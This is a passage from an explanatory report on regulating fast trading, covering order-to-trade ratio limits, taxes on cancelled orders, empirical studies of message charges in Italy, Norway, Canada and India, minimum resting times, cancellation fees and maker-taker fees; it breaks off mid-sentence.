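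A venue that used only one of the two ratios would miss traders who score high only on the other. The regulation counts each cancellation as a separate order. Suppose a trader enters and cancels nine orders to sell 10,000 shares each, and buys 100 shares with a single order. That makes 19 orders for one transaction, a modest ratio of 18 by number. By volume the ratio is 1,800, because the cancelled orders were so large. Another trader enters and cancels 10,000 orders for one share each, then buys 10,000 shares with one order. Its ratio is 20,000 by number but only 2 by volume.

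An annex sets how many orders each kind of message counts as. Changing a limit order counts as two, a cancellation and a new entry. Changing a two-sided quote counts as four. A pegged order, which the exchange moves along with the best price, counts as one however often it moves. A trader that lets the exchange update its orders can therefore have a far lower ratio than one that sends the same updates itself.

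Because of such rules, a limit of 100 in one place can't be compared with a limit of 100 in another. Suppose a market maker changes its bid and offer together 100 times, always less than a second apart, and keeps both within 0.75% of the last price. A plain count gives 200 messages. The EU method gives 400 if the venue treats each bid-offer pair as a quote, Oslo's gives 100, and India's gives zero.

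The 2017 regulation appears to remain in force unamended, though the law around it may change. According to CMS's *EU Capital Markets Integration Proposal*, the Commission proposed a large package of capital-markets reforms on 4 December 2025, which then needed approval from Parliament and the member states. Arendt's *EU Commission proposes radical overhaul of trading and post-trading infrastructures* says the package would move key rules for trading venues from the directive, which each country writes into its own law, to a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also put the largest venues under ESMA's supervision. Neither change would by itself create a common maximum ratio.

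### Taxes on cancelled orders

France and Italy tax quick cancellations. The taxes go to the state and are based on the value of the orders, not the number of trades.

Borsa Italiana's *Equity & Derivatives Markets Workshop* (2013) explains the Italian version. It covers algorithmic orders that a trader cancels or changes within half a second, apart from market making and the search for the best available price on a client's behalf. For each instrument and each day, the ratio is

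(quick cancellations + quick changes) ÷ (new orders + quick changes)

measured, for shares, by the number of shares in the orders. The trader pays tax on the part above 60%. The rate was originally 0.02%, and Italy doubled it to 0.04% from 1 January 2026, as DWF's *2026 Budget Law* (2026) reports.

Suppose a trader enters orders for 100,000 shares at an average price of €10 and cancels 90,000 of them within half a second. The ratio is 90%, so 30,000 shares are above the 60% threshold. The tax on those shares, which are worth €300,000, is €120. If each order was for 100 shares, the trader pays 40 cents for each of 300 excess orders. The Milan exchange's own charge was at most 2.5 cents per order.

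The thresholds are much lower as well. If every order either trades in full or is quickly cancelled, a cancellation share of 60% corresponds to 2.5 orders per trade, and 80% to five. Oslo's limit of 70 corresponds to a share of nearly 99%. Even ordinary market making produces cancellation rates far above 80%, so without exemptions the taxes should catch most fast traders. But market makers are exempt whatever their ratio, and neither tax covers an order cancelled after 0.6 seconds.

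When the tax is based on value, cancelling an order for 10,000 shares costs a hundred times as much as cancelling one for 100 at the same price, though it puts no greater load on the exchange's computers. This makes some sense as a curb on large false orders, but it is a poor way to charge for congestion, since someone stuffing the market with quotes can use very small orders.

The French tax applies to firms operating in France that trade shares on their own account (French Business Law, *Article 235 ter ZD bis of the French General Tax Code*). The law left the exact thresholds to a decree, which set the time window at half a second and the cancellation threshold at 80% (Journal officiel de la République française, *Décret no 2012-957 du 6 août 2012*, 2012). At the French rate of 0.01%, the trader in the Italian example would owe €10.

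France still has the tax, which AMAFI, an association of French financial firms, lists as one of the country's two financial transaction taxes in its *French Financial Transaction Tax Guidelines 2026* (2026). It has raised almost nothing. Labaronne (2018), a member of parliament, tried to repeal it through *Amendement no I-CF1316*, citing official inspectors who had put the yield below €100,000 and pointing out that most high-frequency trading in French shares takes place abroad, beyond the tax's reach. The amendment failed, and a later report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, put the yield at zero. The low yield doesn't show that the tax deterred the behaviour it was aimed at, because most of the trading was never subject to it.

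## What happened to markets when these charges were introduced?

Studies of order-to-trade and message charges in Italy, Norway, Canada and India have conflicting results. After Italy's charge, traders offered fewer shares in the order book. After Canada's, small trades cost more and very large ones cost less. Little changed in Norway. In India, futures became cheaper to trade after the first of two charges, but the second had little effect.

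Each study had to estimate what would have happened without the charge. The usual method, difference in differences, subtracts the change in a similar market without the charge from the change over the same weeks in the market with it. The estimate is reliable only if the two markets would otherwise have changed in similar ways and the charge doesn't affect the comparison market.

### Italy

The Milan exchange began charging for orders beyond 100 per trade on 2 April 2012. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared 51 Italian shares, which made up about 94% of trading in Italian companies, with 51 shares of similar size and turnover from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. They used data from the two months before and the two months after the change.

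Spreads on the Italian shares widened by about 1.4 basis points (hundredths of 1%) and spreads on the foreign shares by 2.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the foreign shares for comparison, the charge might have been blamed for the increase in Italy. Jørgensen and colleagues say the Italian study found a 15% rise in spreads, but the version accepted for publication reports no such effect.

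Depth, the quantity waiting to be traded, fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the best five prices. These percentages seem to be relative to the depth of the foreign shares. Relative to the Italian shares' own earlier depth, the same estimates give falls of about 16% and 22%, which are still large. Depth at the best prices fell most in the larger companies and showed no clear change in the smaller ones.

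When depth falls but the spread stays the same, only people who place large orders are hurt. Suppose sellers offer 200 shares at $10.02, 300 at $10.03 and 500 at $10.04. If the 300 shrink to 100, a buyer of 100 shares still pays $10.02, but a buyer of 400 has to pay $10.04 for the last 100. In Milan, prices also moved further after each trade. Friederich and Payne found that the move from just before a trade to ten trades later rose from about 1.0 to 1.5 basis points.

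Losing false orders would have done no harm, but Friederich and Payne think the missing orders were probably genuine, because depth also fell at the best prices, where an order stands a good chance of trading. The larger price moves also suggest that the lost orders had been absorbing trades.

Few traders took their orders to rival venues, which had no such charge. Milan's share of trading slipped from 81.7% to 78.7%. Friederich and Payne found that depth at the best prices fell even when they combined the order books of all the electronic venues. They suggest that the other venues relied on Milan for prices, or that the same few market makers supplied quotes everywhere.

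CONSOB, the Italian market regulator, found that only seven of roughly 90 exchange members had averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and one of those had averaged 1,947. The market's average daily ratio had ranged between 30 and 200. It fell to 10 or less under the charge, which raised almost no revenue.

This was a strong response to a charge capped at €1,000 a day. Friederich and Payne suspect the firms feared that CONSOB, the regulator that had asked for the charge, would do something worse if they carried on as before. If so, the study measures the combined effect of a small fee and a regulator's implied threat.

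The results held when Friederich and Payne followed the market for four months after the change. But *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, reports that Capelle-Blancard found no significant effect on trading costs or volatility in Italy over a longer horizon. The damage may have faded as firms adjusted.

### Oslo

The Oslo exchange announced its charge in May 2012 and introduced it on 1 September. The average share's order-to-trade ratio fell from 24.4 in the autumn of 2011 to 16.7 a year later. Most of that decline came before the charge, since the ratio was already down to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012.

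Jørgensen and colleagues therefore compared May with September for two groups of shares. The ratio had exceeded 50 on at least one day between January and April in the first group, where the charge was more likely to matter, but not in the second. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how spreads, depth or volatility changed. The ratio fell by about 11 more in the first group, but that difference was not significant either.

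The test was better at detecting changes in spreads than in depth. With the fullest set of controls, the estimated effect on spreads was 0.03 percentage points, give or take 0.23, in a market where the average spread was 2.8%, which rules out a widening of more than about a tenth. The estimated effect on depth was a fall of 48,000 kroner, give or take 100,000, from a market average of 267,000, so the test could easily have missed a fall as large as Italy's.

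A comparison with other venues was more encouraging. Spreads and volatility fell in Oslo relative to the same shares on the largest rival exchange, though the evidence for both changes was weak. Oslo also kept its share of price discovery, meaning new information still reached prices there as often as before. Traders don't seem to have moved elsewhere.

Jørgensen and colleagues found 64 cases in which an exchange member had an order-to-trade ratio above 50 in a share in May. By September, those ratios had fallen by 36% on average. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because an extreme month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Within September, members with high ratios in the first half of the month cut them by only 3% on average in the second half.

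The exchange told the researchers that no trader had yet paid the charge. Firms may have rewritten their programs to stay under the limit, or Oslo's exemptions may have kept them under it from the start. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its counts include messages the exchange exempted.

### Canada

Canada's regulator began charging for messages on 1 April 2012. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) studies about 1.2 million large trades, each worth at least 100,000 Canadian dollars, in 181 heavily traded shares. Its data identify each trader by a code, so a large purchase or sale can be traced through its many small parts.

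High-frequency traders sent 21% fewer orders and made 15% fewer trades in the three months after the change than in the three months before. Because both fell, their orders per trade dropped only from about 22 to 21, so a regulator watching that ratio would have largely missed the decline in activity.

Korajczyk and Murphy measured the cost of a large trade as the gap between the average price the trader got and the mid-price when the trade began. They split this cost into a fixed part, similar to the spread, and a part that grows with the size of the trade. The fixed part rose by 3.0 basis points after the change. The other part grew more slowly with size than before, by about 15%. Together, the estimates give

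change in cost = 3.0 − 0.98 × ln(size ÷ 100,000)

where the result is in basis points and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Size of trade (Canadian dollars) | Change in cost (basis points) | Change in cost (dollars) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | +3.0 | +30 |
| 500,000 | +1.4 | +71 |
| 2.1 million | 0 | 0 |
| 5 million | −0.8 | −420 |

Only 7% of the trades were above the break-even size of $2.1 million, but they accounted for about 45% of the value traded in the sample.

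Korajczyk and Murphy infer that market makers widened their spreads to recover the fee. The fee also made it less attractive for market makers to move their quotes away from a large buyer or seller, because they had to pay for each message. Traders whose past trades had been profitable gained the most. The part of their trading cost that grows with trade size fell by about 28%. Market makers lose money to such traders, so part of this saving probably came from the market makers, and smaller traders paid for it through the wider spread.

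This fall doesn't contradict the rise in price impact in Milan. Friederich and Payne averaged the price move after every trade, and most trades are small. Korajczyk and Murphy measured how much more it costs to trade a large quantity than a small one.

The main Canadian estimate compares the market before and after the change, without a second market for comparison. It allows for the market's overall movement during each trade, but anything else that changed in Canada that April could have affected the result. A similar before-and-after comparison in Milan, for example, would have found that spreads widened by 1.4 basis points, which the charge probably didn't cause.

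Malinova, Park and Riordan studied the same fee and found that trading costs for retail investors rose by 0.9 basis points, or nine cents on a $1,000 trade, as Korajczyk and Murphy report. Costs rose by 4.9 basis points for institutions that used only orders that traded immediately, but did not change significantly for institutions that also used waiting orders. Jørgensen and colleagues report that Malinova, Park and Riordan also measured a 9% rise in quoted spreads and attributed it to fast market makers pulling back.

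### India

India's National Stock Exchange has had two order-to-trade charges. It introduced the first, on derivatives, in October 2009 because members were sending many orders that rarely traded, which delayed everyone else. This charge covered all traders and all orders. In July 2012 the regulator, SEBI, required a second charge in response to wider concern about algorithmic trading. The second charge covered only algorithmic orders more than 1% away from the last price, and it exempted designated market makers.

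Aggarwal and colleagues studied both charges using single-stock futures, contracts to buy or sell a company's shares at a later date. They matched companies that had futures with similar companies that didn't, and compared the futures of the first group with the shares of the second. They had 39 pairs for 2009 and 41 for 2012, with about three months of data before and after each change.

| Measure in the futures market | Level before October 2009 | Estimated effect | Level before July 2012 | Estimated effect |
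|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Order-to-trade ratio | 25.8 | −4.2 | 69.4 | Not significant |
| Half the spread (basis points) | 19 | −5.8 | 17 | −4.1 |
| Cost of trading 500,000 rupees at once (basis points) | 24 | −4.6 | 23 | Not significant |
| Depth at the best five prices | | +15% | | Not significant |
| Volatility of five-second returns, scaled to a day | 14.5% | −3.5 points | 13.8% | −2.8 points |
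| Variation in the cost of trading 500,000 rupees (basis points) | 17 | −6.6 | 14 | Not significant |

Almost every measure improved after the 2009 charge, except that prices took slightly longer to absorb news when measured over a few seconds. This effect disappeared over longer intervals. Some message traffic moved to the companies' shares, where no charge applied. The order-to-trade ratio for those shares rose by about a quarter, and their depth also rose.

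After the 2012 charge, traders placed fewer orders outside the exempt band, but the overall order-to-trade ratio did not clearly fall. Spreads and volatility declined, though Aggarwal and colleagues couldn't explain why, since orders at the best prices were exempt. They concluded that the charge had done little.

The fall in the order-to-trade ratio in 2009 came mainly from traders who were neither institutions nor firms trading on their own account, a mixed group that included informal fund managers and retail investors. Adverse selection fell for traders whose waiting orders were filled. It fell most for firms trading on their own account, which also left their orders in the market about a third longer. The charge seems to have improved the market by removing order traffic that had made it risky to keep a quote in the book.

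### Why the Indian result changed between drafts

The first draft of the Indian study, *Do regulatory hurdles on algorithmic trading work?* (2015), reported that the 2009 charge made the market worse. It compared futures on the fifty companies in the Nifty, India's main share index, with the same companies' shares. Relative to the shares, spreads in the futures widened by about six basis points, and depth at the best five prices fell by about 9%.

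Two years later, a second draft, *When do regulatory hurdles work?* (2017), reported that trading had become cheaper. Aggarwal and colleagues had changed both the sample and the method. They explained that a company's own shares make a poor comparison, because a charge on futures pushes some traders into the shares. Suppose the charge has no effect on the futures spread, but the arriving traders narrow the spread on the shares by two basis points. Subtracting the change in the shares from the change in the futures would then make the futures spread appear to have widened by two basis points.

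This flaw probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. In the first draft, the average futures spread, weighted by company size, rose from 6 basis points before the charge to 21 afterwards, while the shares' spread hardly changed. Almost all of the apparent damage therefore came from the wider futures spread, and a different comparison group wouldn't have removed it.

The choice of companies may have mattered more. The later version leaves out most of India's 100 most heavily traded shares, because nearly all of those companies had futures and the researchers couldn't find similar companies without futures to compare them with. Its comparison is better and its results are more reliable, but the favourable results come from 39 less heavily traded companies. It remains unclear whether the charge helped or hurt futures trading for India's most heavily traded companies.

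### Testing the explanations

| Charge | Orders that escaped it | Who cut back | Alternative without the charge | Result |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Italy, 2012 | Cancellations and changes | Probably a handful of fast firms | Rival venues | Less depth, larger price moves |
| Oslo, 2012 | Orders older than a second; improvements | Some members with high ratios | Rival venues | No clear change |
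| Canada, 2012 | None, as there was no free allowance | Fast traders, including market makers | None within Canada | Wider spreads, cheaper very large trades |
| India, 2009 | None | Mainly traders outside institutions and own-account firms | The companies' shares | Cheaper trading, more depth |
| India, 2012 | Orders within 1% of the last price; market makers | No clear overall change | The companies' shares | Little change |

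Jørgensen and colleagues think Oslo avoided Italy's problems because it exempted the orders that market makers need. The Indian charge of 2009 counts against this view, because it exempted no orders and the market still improved. Exemptions seem to limit both the harm and the good that a charge can do. In the futures on India's fifty leading companies, for example, fewer than 2% of order messages fell outside the exempt band in 2013, according to the first draft by Aggarwal and colleagues.

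The results fit better with an explanation based on which traders the charges affected. Market makers sent more than 80% of fast traders' orders in Swedish data that Friederich and Payne cite, so a charge on fast trading usually falls on them. In Canada, market makers pulled back and spreads widened. Friederich and Payne couldn't see who sent each order in Milan, but the few firms above the limit probably also dominated fast trading there.

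Many of the orders that disappeared in India in 2009 had never added to depth, because they were immediate-or-cancel orders, which trade on arrival or lapse instead of waiting in the book. Traders used them to chase price differences between markets. The exchange had to process each one, so losing them should free capacity without removing anyone's quotes. According to the first draft, such orders from people trading without algorithms fell from 28% of all orders to 3% after the charge. But this count comes from the fifty leading companies, where the same draft found wider spreads, so it can't prove that the missing orders explain the improvement elsewhere.

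The state of the exchange's systems may also have mattered. Khomyn and Putniņš warn that a message fee could backfire, but their warning applies to a market with spare capacity. The Indian exchange, by contrast, said in 2009 that excess orders were slowing its members down, and it cut the charge in July 2010 after upgrading its systems. A charge on messages does the most good when each message delays someone, as Pigou's argument predicts.

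Whether traders can avoid a charge by trading elsewhere doesn't predict whether the charge does harm. Milan's traders could move to other venues, so the charge should have taken business from the exchange without harming the market as a whole, but combined depth across all venues fell. Canada's fee covered every Canadian marketplace, and trading costs also rose. Message traffic clearly moved only in India, from futures to shares, and depth increased in both markets.

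Aggarwal and colleagues argue that a charge works better when it is designed to correct a particular fault, such as an overloaded system, than when it responds to public unease about fast trading. The two Indian charges fit this argument, as does Oslo's, which was aimed at needless messages. But a clear purpose doesn't help much if the formula doesn't distinguish useful messages from useless ones. Direct Edge also had a practical aim when it introduced its American scheme in June 2012, but it dropped the scheme after three months. The exchange found that the scheme had discouraged traders from placing orders behind the best price and from quoting thinly traded shares.

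The motive for a charge can still affect how firms respond. In all these markets, the trading firms had staff who could read an announcement, judge how serious the authorities were and rewrite their programs. That may be why a charge capped at €1,000 a day had such a large effect in Milan. A program that responded only to fees deducted from its profit would not have reacted to the prospect of further regulation.

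Five charges are too few to decide between at least four possible explanations. Most plausibly, a charge harms a market when it falls on firms whose quotes other people trade against, and can help when it removes orders that only take up capacity.

### Did the charges make markets steadier?

These studies provide much more evidence about the cost of trading than about stability. Friederich and Payne used volatility only as a control, so they compared depth at a given level of volatility and did not test whether the charge changed volatility itself. Their finding that prices moved further after each trade is still a bad sign, because such a market is less able to absorb a sudden wave of selling.

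The Oslo study did measure volatility, using price changes over ten minutes, and found no significant effect, with a margin of error of about a fifth of the usual level in either direction. The best evidence of a steadier market comes from India in 2009, where volatility fell by about a quarter and the cost of trading varied less. But that volatility was measured using price changes over five seconds, so the fall doesn't show that a crash became less likely.

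These results don't show how much depth remains when traders most need it. The Indian study measured depth every second and used each day's median, which would barely have moved if every quote had vanished for five minutes of a session lasting more than six hours. The studies also covered only one to four months on each side of the change, which is too short to show whether a charge makes rare crashes like the one in May 2010 more or less likely.

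According to Korajczyk and Murphy, Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam's model of fast market making predicts that a message fee narrows spreads when volatility is low and widens them when it is high. If that is right, an average over mostly calm days could show no harm, or even a benefit, from a charge that makes market makers less willing to quote on the most volatile days.

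## What would a minimum resting time do, and how does it compare with a cancellation fee?

A minimum resting time, half a second in the best-known proposal, would make quotes last longer, but market makers would probably offer worse prices or fewer shares, especially in volatile markets. A cancellation fee has some of the same drawbacks, but a market maker can pay a small charge to cancel a quote and avoid a large loss.

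Almost all the evidence comes from theory and simulation. *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016) cites a 2011 review that found only two real-world cases of a minimum resting time, at the trading firm ICAP and on the Istanbul Stock Exchange.

### What happens to a stale order

For example, a share might have a best bid of $10.00 and a lowest offer of $10.02, which puts the mid-price at $10.01. A market maker has just offered 100 shares at $10.02 and must leave the offer in place for 500 milliseconds. After 100 milliseconds, good news raises the share's value by two ticks, to $10.03. The market maker tries to cancel, but the exchange rejects the message. Another trader buys the 100 shares at $10.02 and gains $1.00. This trader has to be faster than anyone else who wants the shares, but not faster than the market maker.

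The market maker has to recover such losses from its ordinary customers. Suppose its other costs are one cent a share, so that quoting one cent from the mid-price just covers them, and that without the rule it would always cancel in time. While the offer is frozen, q is the chance that an ordinary customer takes it, p is the chance that news makes it stale and someone else takes it, and J is the size of the price move. If the market maker quotes a further distance e from the mid-price, it gains e on each ordinary trade and loses J − e on each stale one. It breaks even when

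q × e = p × (J − e)

which gives

e = J × p ÷ (p + q)

With J at two cents, p at 5% and q at 15%, e is half a cent. The market maker needs that much more on each side of the quote, so the spread widens from two cents to three.

| Market | Chance of a stale trade (p) | Chance of an ordinary trade (q) | Extra distance on each side | Break-even spread |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm | 1% | 15% | 0.125 cents | 2.25 cents |
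| Volatile | 5% | 15% | 0.5 cents | 3 cents |
| Very volatile | 15% | 15% | 1 cent | 4 cents |

The rule costs little in a calm market and a lot in a volatile one. The spread need not exceed four cents in this example, because at that width news that moves the price by two cents leaves no profit in trading against the old quote. But wider quotes attract fewer customers, which lowers q and raises the break-even spread sooner than the table shows. With a one-cent tick, the market maker also can't widen its spread by a quarter of a cent, so it would have to add a full cent or offer fewer shares.

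The rule favours traders who use market orders, because they can still act the moment news arrives. Farmer and Skouras, in *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, explain that speed earns money in three ways: by taking other people's stale orders, by cancelling one's own before anyone takes them, and by getting a better place in the queue. A resting time hampers cancelling and leaves more stale orders to take. Fast traders would therefore still race each other, but to take orders rather than to cancel them. Small investors who use market orders wouldn't gain, since they are too slow to catch stale orders and would pay the wider spread.

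If the exchange replaces the resting time with a five-cent fee for each cancellation, the market maker will pay it when the news arrives to avoid losing $1.00. A fee stops only cancellations worth less to the market maker than the fee, while a resting time also blocks the most valuable ones. *High Frequency Market Making* (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, 2017) describes a resting time as an infinite tax on cancellations that applies only briefly.

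Even this small fee would cost a cent a share at twenty cancellations per trade, and it would add two cents to the spread.

### Europe and Australia considered the rule and dropped it

In a 2010 consultation on its market rules, the European Commission suggested that exchanges either make orders rest for a minimum period or cap each trader's ratio of orders to trades. In September 2012 the European Parliament's economic affairs committee voted 45 to zero for reforms that included a resting time of half a second, according to Fox Business' *EU Lawmakers Support Curbs on High Frequency Share Trade*. Markus Ferber, who was steering the law through Parliament, said it would make "purely speculative business with high-frequency transactions" unattractive, The Peninsula reported.

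The full Parliament backed the package on 26 October, but the vote only gave Ferber a mandate to negotiate with the member states (Agence Europe, *EP gives Markus Ferber a robust MiFID II negotiating mandate*, 2012). The final directive, MiFID II (2014), left out the resting time and kept the limit on unexecuted orders. Australia's securities regulator proposed a resting time for small orders only, and dropped the proposal in 2013.

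While Europe was debating the rule, the British government's Foresight project on computer trading commissioned several assessments of it. The three discussed here differed on how much harm fast trading does, but none recommended a resting time.

### The Foresight papers' objections

Farmer and Skouras thought markets had become harmfully fast, and they expected some benefits from a minimum resting time. The order book would change less often, so traders could follow it with cheaper equipment. Anyone who saw a new order would know that its sender couldn't withdraw it for a while, and spoofing would be harder. But they called the rule on its own "a terrible idea" because it would handicap waiting orders but not market orders.

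They estimated how much traders could gain each year by taking stale orders:

gain = M × v × σ × √(T ÷ 2π)

Here M is the number of trades a year, v the average value of a trade, σ the volatility over one second, and T the resting time in seconds. The estimate assumes a billion European trades a year of €20,000 each and a daily volatility of 2%, or about 0.012% over one second. With a resting time of one second, the gain is about €940 million a year, or 94 cents per trade. For the half second that Parliament wanted, the same formula gives about €665 million, so halving the resting time removes less than a third of the cost.

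Farmer and Skouras offered this as a rough guide and thought other reasonable calculations could give anything from €100 million to €5 billion. The formula treats every order that trades as if its sender had been unable to move it for the full second. Many orders will have waited longer than that before trading, and their senders will have been free to cancel them, which is a reason to prefer the lower part of the range.

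Brogaard (2011), in *Minimum quote life and maximum order message-to-trade ratio*, questioned how much a minimum resting time would help people who trade by hand. A blink takes 200 to 300 milliseconds and entering an order takes more than 200 milliseconds, so a person has little time to see a quote and trade against it if it rests for only half a second.

Brogaard worried mainly about volatile markets. A market maker that can withdraw its quotes at any moment can risk quoting while news is arriving quickly. Under a minimum resting time, it would have to leave each new quote in place for a set period, so it may prefer to wait until the market settles. The rule could then make quotes disappear, which it was meant to prevent. Brogaard thought the rule would help in one case, a disruption shorter than the resting time, when frozen quotes might absorb a sudden burst of selling. But he expected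 such cases to be rare, and the crash of May 2010 lasted far too long to be one of them.

Both papers describe a cap on the order-to-trade ratio as milder than a minimum resting time, because it would not freeze any orders until a trader reached the limit. Farmer and Skouras thought a cap near the market average, around 20 orders per trade, would do little harm or good, but they expected a cap of two to have a huge effect.

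### A simulated crash

The third Foresight paper, Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott's *Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers*, tested resting times on a simulated crash. The simulated market received 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders each second, at random prices between 1 and 100, and supply and demand balanced at about 50. After 150 seconds, a single order to sell 1,000 units used up much of the buy orders waiting in the market.

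They ran this crash in two markets, one where every order stayed until it traded and one where half the traders' orders lapsed after a millisecond. The short-lived orders left the market with less depth, wider spreads and more variable prices. The crash may also have done more damage and taken longer to recover from, but the evidence for that was less clear. But short-lived orders had no significant effect on prices when fast traders kept sending them at fixed prices near the balance, 48 to buy and 52 to sell.

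The simulation favors minimum resting times because it includes their main benefit, a fuller order book, but leaves out their main drawback, the risk that news makes an order a bad one before the trader can cancel it. Orders also arrive at the same rate and in the same range of prices whatever the rule, so traders don't quote more cautiously when they can't cancel. Brewer and colleagues acknowledged that their result depended on very specific conditions.

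They got better results from a call market, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time and trades them all at one price. With an auction every second, the buying side took about 75 seconds to recover from the crash, compared with 140 in the ordinary market. In another run, most buyers stayed away after the crash and returned gradually. The buying side began to recover after about 15 seconds with call auctions and 40 without.

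The effect of circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, depended on how the exchange handled orders during the halt. If it collected new orders and matched them in one auction on reopening, depth returned, though ordinary trading then used some of it up. If it refused new orders for ten seconds and kept the old book, the shortage of buy orders remained when trading resumed. Brewer and colleagues believed markets usually need no intervention, but they recommended switching to call auctions until prices stabilise if a sudden fall threatens lasting disruption.

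### Models in which market makers respond

Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam model a single fast market maker that can change its behaviour. It can revise its quotes ten times a second on average, while its slower customers send about one order a second. The share's value jumps by four cents about ten times a minute, and arbitrageurs then try to trade against any outdated quote. The market maker gets imperfect signals about its next customer, including whether that customer is impatient enough to accept a worse price. When it expects an impatient customer, it withdraws its best quote and moves one tick further away.

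A resting time makes this tactic harder. Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam used a random resting time averaging 500 milliseconds, which is easier to handle mathematically than a fixed one. In a calm market, the market maker sent fewer quotes but left them in place longer, and the average spread narrowed. As price jumps became more frequent, the risk of being caught with a stale quote grew, and the spread became wider than without the rule. A tax of up to 0.1% on each cancelled order had the same effects. Both measures reduced the market maker's profit.

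The benefit in calm markets probably depends on weak competition. Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam tested both measures with no rival at the best price. Elsewhere in the paper, adding a slower competitor was enough alone to make the fast market maker less inclined to quote further away, because it risked losing its place in the queue. A resting time or a tax would therefore have less of this behaviour to prevent in a heavily traded share with many market makers. The model also rules out moving to another exchange.

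*Market Making with Minimum Resting Times* (Cartea and Wang, 2018) studies many identical market makers who choose how far from the share's value to quote and how many shares to offer. They receive no signals about their customers, so they have no such tactic for a resting time to discourage. The longer the resting time, the further from the share's value they quote. They also offer the smallest quantity the exchange allows, because each extra share adds to the expected loss from a stale order. When volatility is higher, they quote even further away.

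Cartea and Wang also found that a longer resting time increased market makers' profits, the opposite of Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam's result. But they measured profit per order, up to the end of the resting time, and a longer period gives each order a better chance of trading with an ordinary customer. A higher profit per order doesn't mean market makers would earn more in a day.

Jacob Leal and Napoletano simulated flash crashes, defined as price falls of at least 5% with a recovery within half an hour. The fast traders in their simulation become active when the price moves far enough, choose at random whether to buy or sell, and place large orders close to the best price on the other side of the book, so they aren't conventional market makers. Each run covered 1,200 simulated minutes. Runs with fast traders had 4.6 flash crashes on average, lasting about seven minutes each, while runs without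 them had none.

Resting times and cancellation fees both reduced volatility and the number of crashes, but the remaining crashes lasted longer. Fast traders normally help refill the order book after a crash, and their quick cancellations remove orders based on old prices. When they had to leave those orders in place, spreads stayed wide. A circuit breaker that halted trading before prices could fall by 5% eliminated crashes, but one that halted trading after the fall raised their average length to about 13 minutes.

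These results provide little evidence about a half-second rule. The simulation's shortest step is a minute, so even its shortest resting time is 120 times as long as Parliament's. Since crashes in the simulation occur only when fast traders are present, almost any measure that restrains those traders is also likely to make crashes rarer.

### Comparing the two measures

| Effect on | Minimum resting time | Cancellation fee |
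|:---|:---|:---|
| Spread in calm markets | Narrower with one dominant market maker (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam); wider with many identical ones (Cartea and Wang) | Narrower with one dominant market maker (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam) |
| Spread in volatile markets | Wider (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam; Cartea and Wang) | Wider (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam) |
| Depth | Greater if traders don't adapt (Brewer and colleagues); the minimum allowed if they do (Cartea and Wang) | More quoting at the best price in calm markets, less in volatile ones (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam) |
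| Volatility | Lower (Jacob Leal and Napoletano; Brewer and colleagues) | Lower (Jacob Leal and Napoletano) |
| Recovery from a crash | Slower (Jacob Leal and Napoletano); possibly faster (Brewer and colleagues) | Slower (Jacob Leal and Napoletano) |

The simulations give different results on recovery partly because the old orders in them differ. In Brewer and colleagues' simulation, the crash is an accident that doesn't change the asset's value, so an old order to buy near 50 is still sensible and helps the price return. In Jacob Leal and Napoletano's market, many of the old orders are left over from the crash itself and slow the recovery.

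Neither measure has a clear advantage on spreads or stability in the models. The main argument for a fee is that it limits a market maker's worst loss. When serious news arrives, the market maker can pay the fee and cancel its quotes, so a regulator who sets the fee somewhat wrong does limited damage. A resting time exposes the market maker to the whole price move, and shortening it reduces that exposure only modestly. A fee can still do harm, as the loss of depth after Milan introduced its order-to-trade charge suggests. It also can't guarantee that a quote will stay available for a minimum time, as a resting time does.

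As a compromise, Farmer and Skouras suggested charging traders only for orders they cancel before a set time. Oslo's charge and the French and Italian taxes roughly follow this design. In the example above, the market maker would pay five cents to withdraw its offer after 100 milliseconds and nothing after 600. Brogaard similarly suggested that exchanges pay makers smaller rebates for orders they can cancel quickly.

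### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Other designs, such as speed bumps, try to remove the race between cancelling an order and taking it. A speed bump delays incoming messages by a fraction of a second. If it delays only orders that would trade at once, it has the opposite effect to a resting time, because the market maker can withdraw a stale quote before anyone can trade against it. But a quote may also vanish while an ordinary customer's order is waiting, which is the complaint that made resting times attractive.

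A batch auction is a call market that runs all day. If news arrives between auctions, the market maker usually has time to cancel its orders. If it doesn't, traders who want its shares have to outbid each other, and being a microsecond faster gains them nothing. Farmer and Skouras proposed holding an auction about once a second, at random moments so that nobody could profit from acting at the last instant. They pointed to Taiwan's share-index futures market, which had shortened the gap between auctions from two minutes to ten seconds with no clear effect on market quality.

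They also wanted exchanges to share each trade pro rata among the waiting orders. Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam tested that change in a continuous market and found that it widened spreads. The fast market maker could no longer count on being first in the queue, so it had less reason to quote at the best price.

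## What do maker-taker fees change, and can they steady a market?

A maker-taker fee moves money from takers, whose orders trade at once, to makers, whose orders were waiting. If quotes can adjust freely, they move by about the amount of the rebate, and both sides end up with much the same price after fees as before. If the tick size keeps quotes from adjusting, the rebate attracts more orders to the best price. There is hardly any evidence on whether those extra orders stay in the market during a crash. The fee applies only to trades, so it does not directly discourage cancellations.

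### Where the money goes

*Trading Fees and Efficiency in Limit Order Markets* (Colliard and Foucault, 2011) gives the example of NYSE Arca, an American exchange. In 2011 it charged takers 30 cents per 100 shares, paid makers a rebate of 23 cents and kept the remaining seven.

Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.02. If a buyer's market order takes the offer, the buyer pays 1,002.30 cents a share, including a 0.30-cent fee, and the seller receives 1,002.23 cents, including a 0.23-cent rebate.

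If the buyer changes their mind and sells at the bid, they get 1,000.00 cents minus another fee, or 999.70. Buying and selling has cost them 2.60 cents a share, although the screen showed a spread of two cents. In general,
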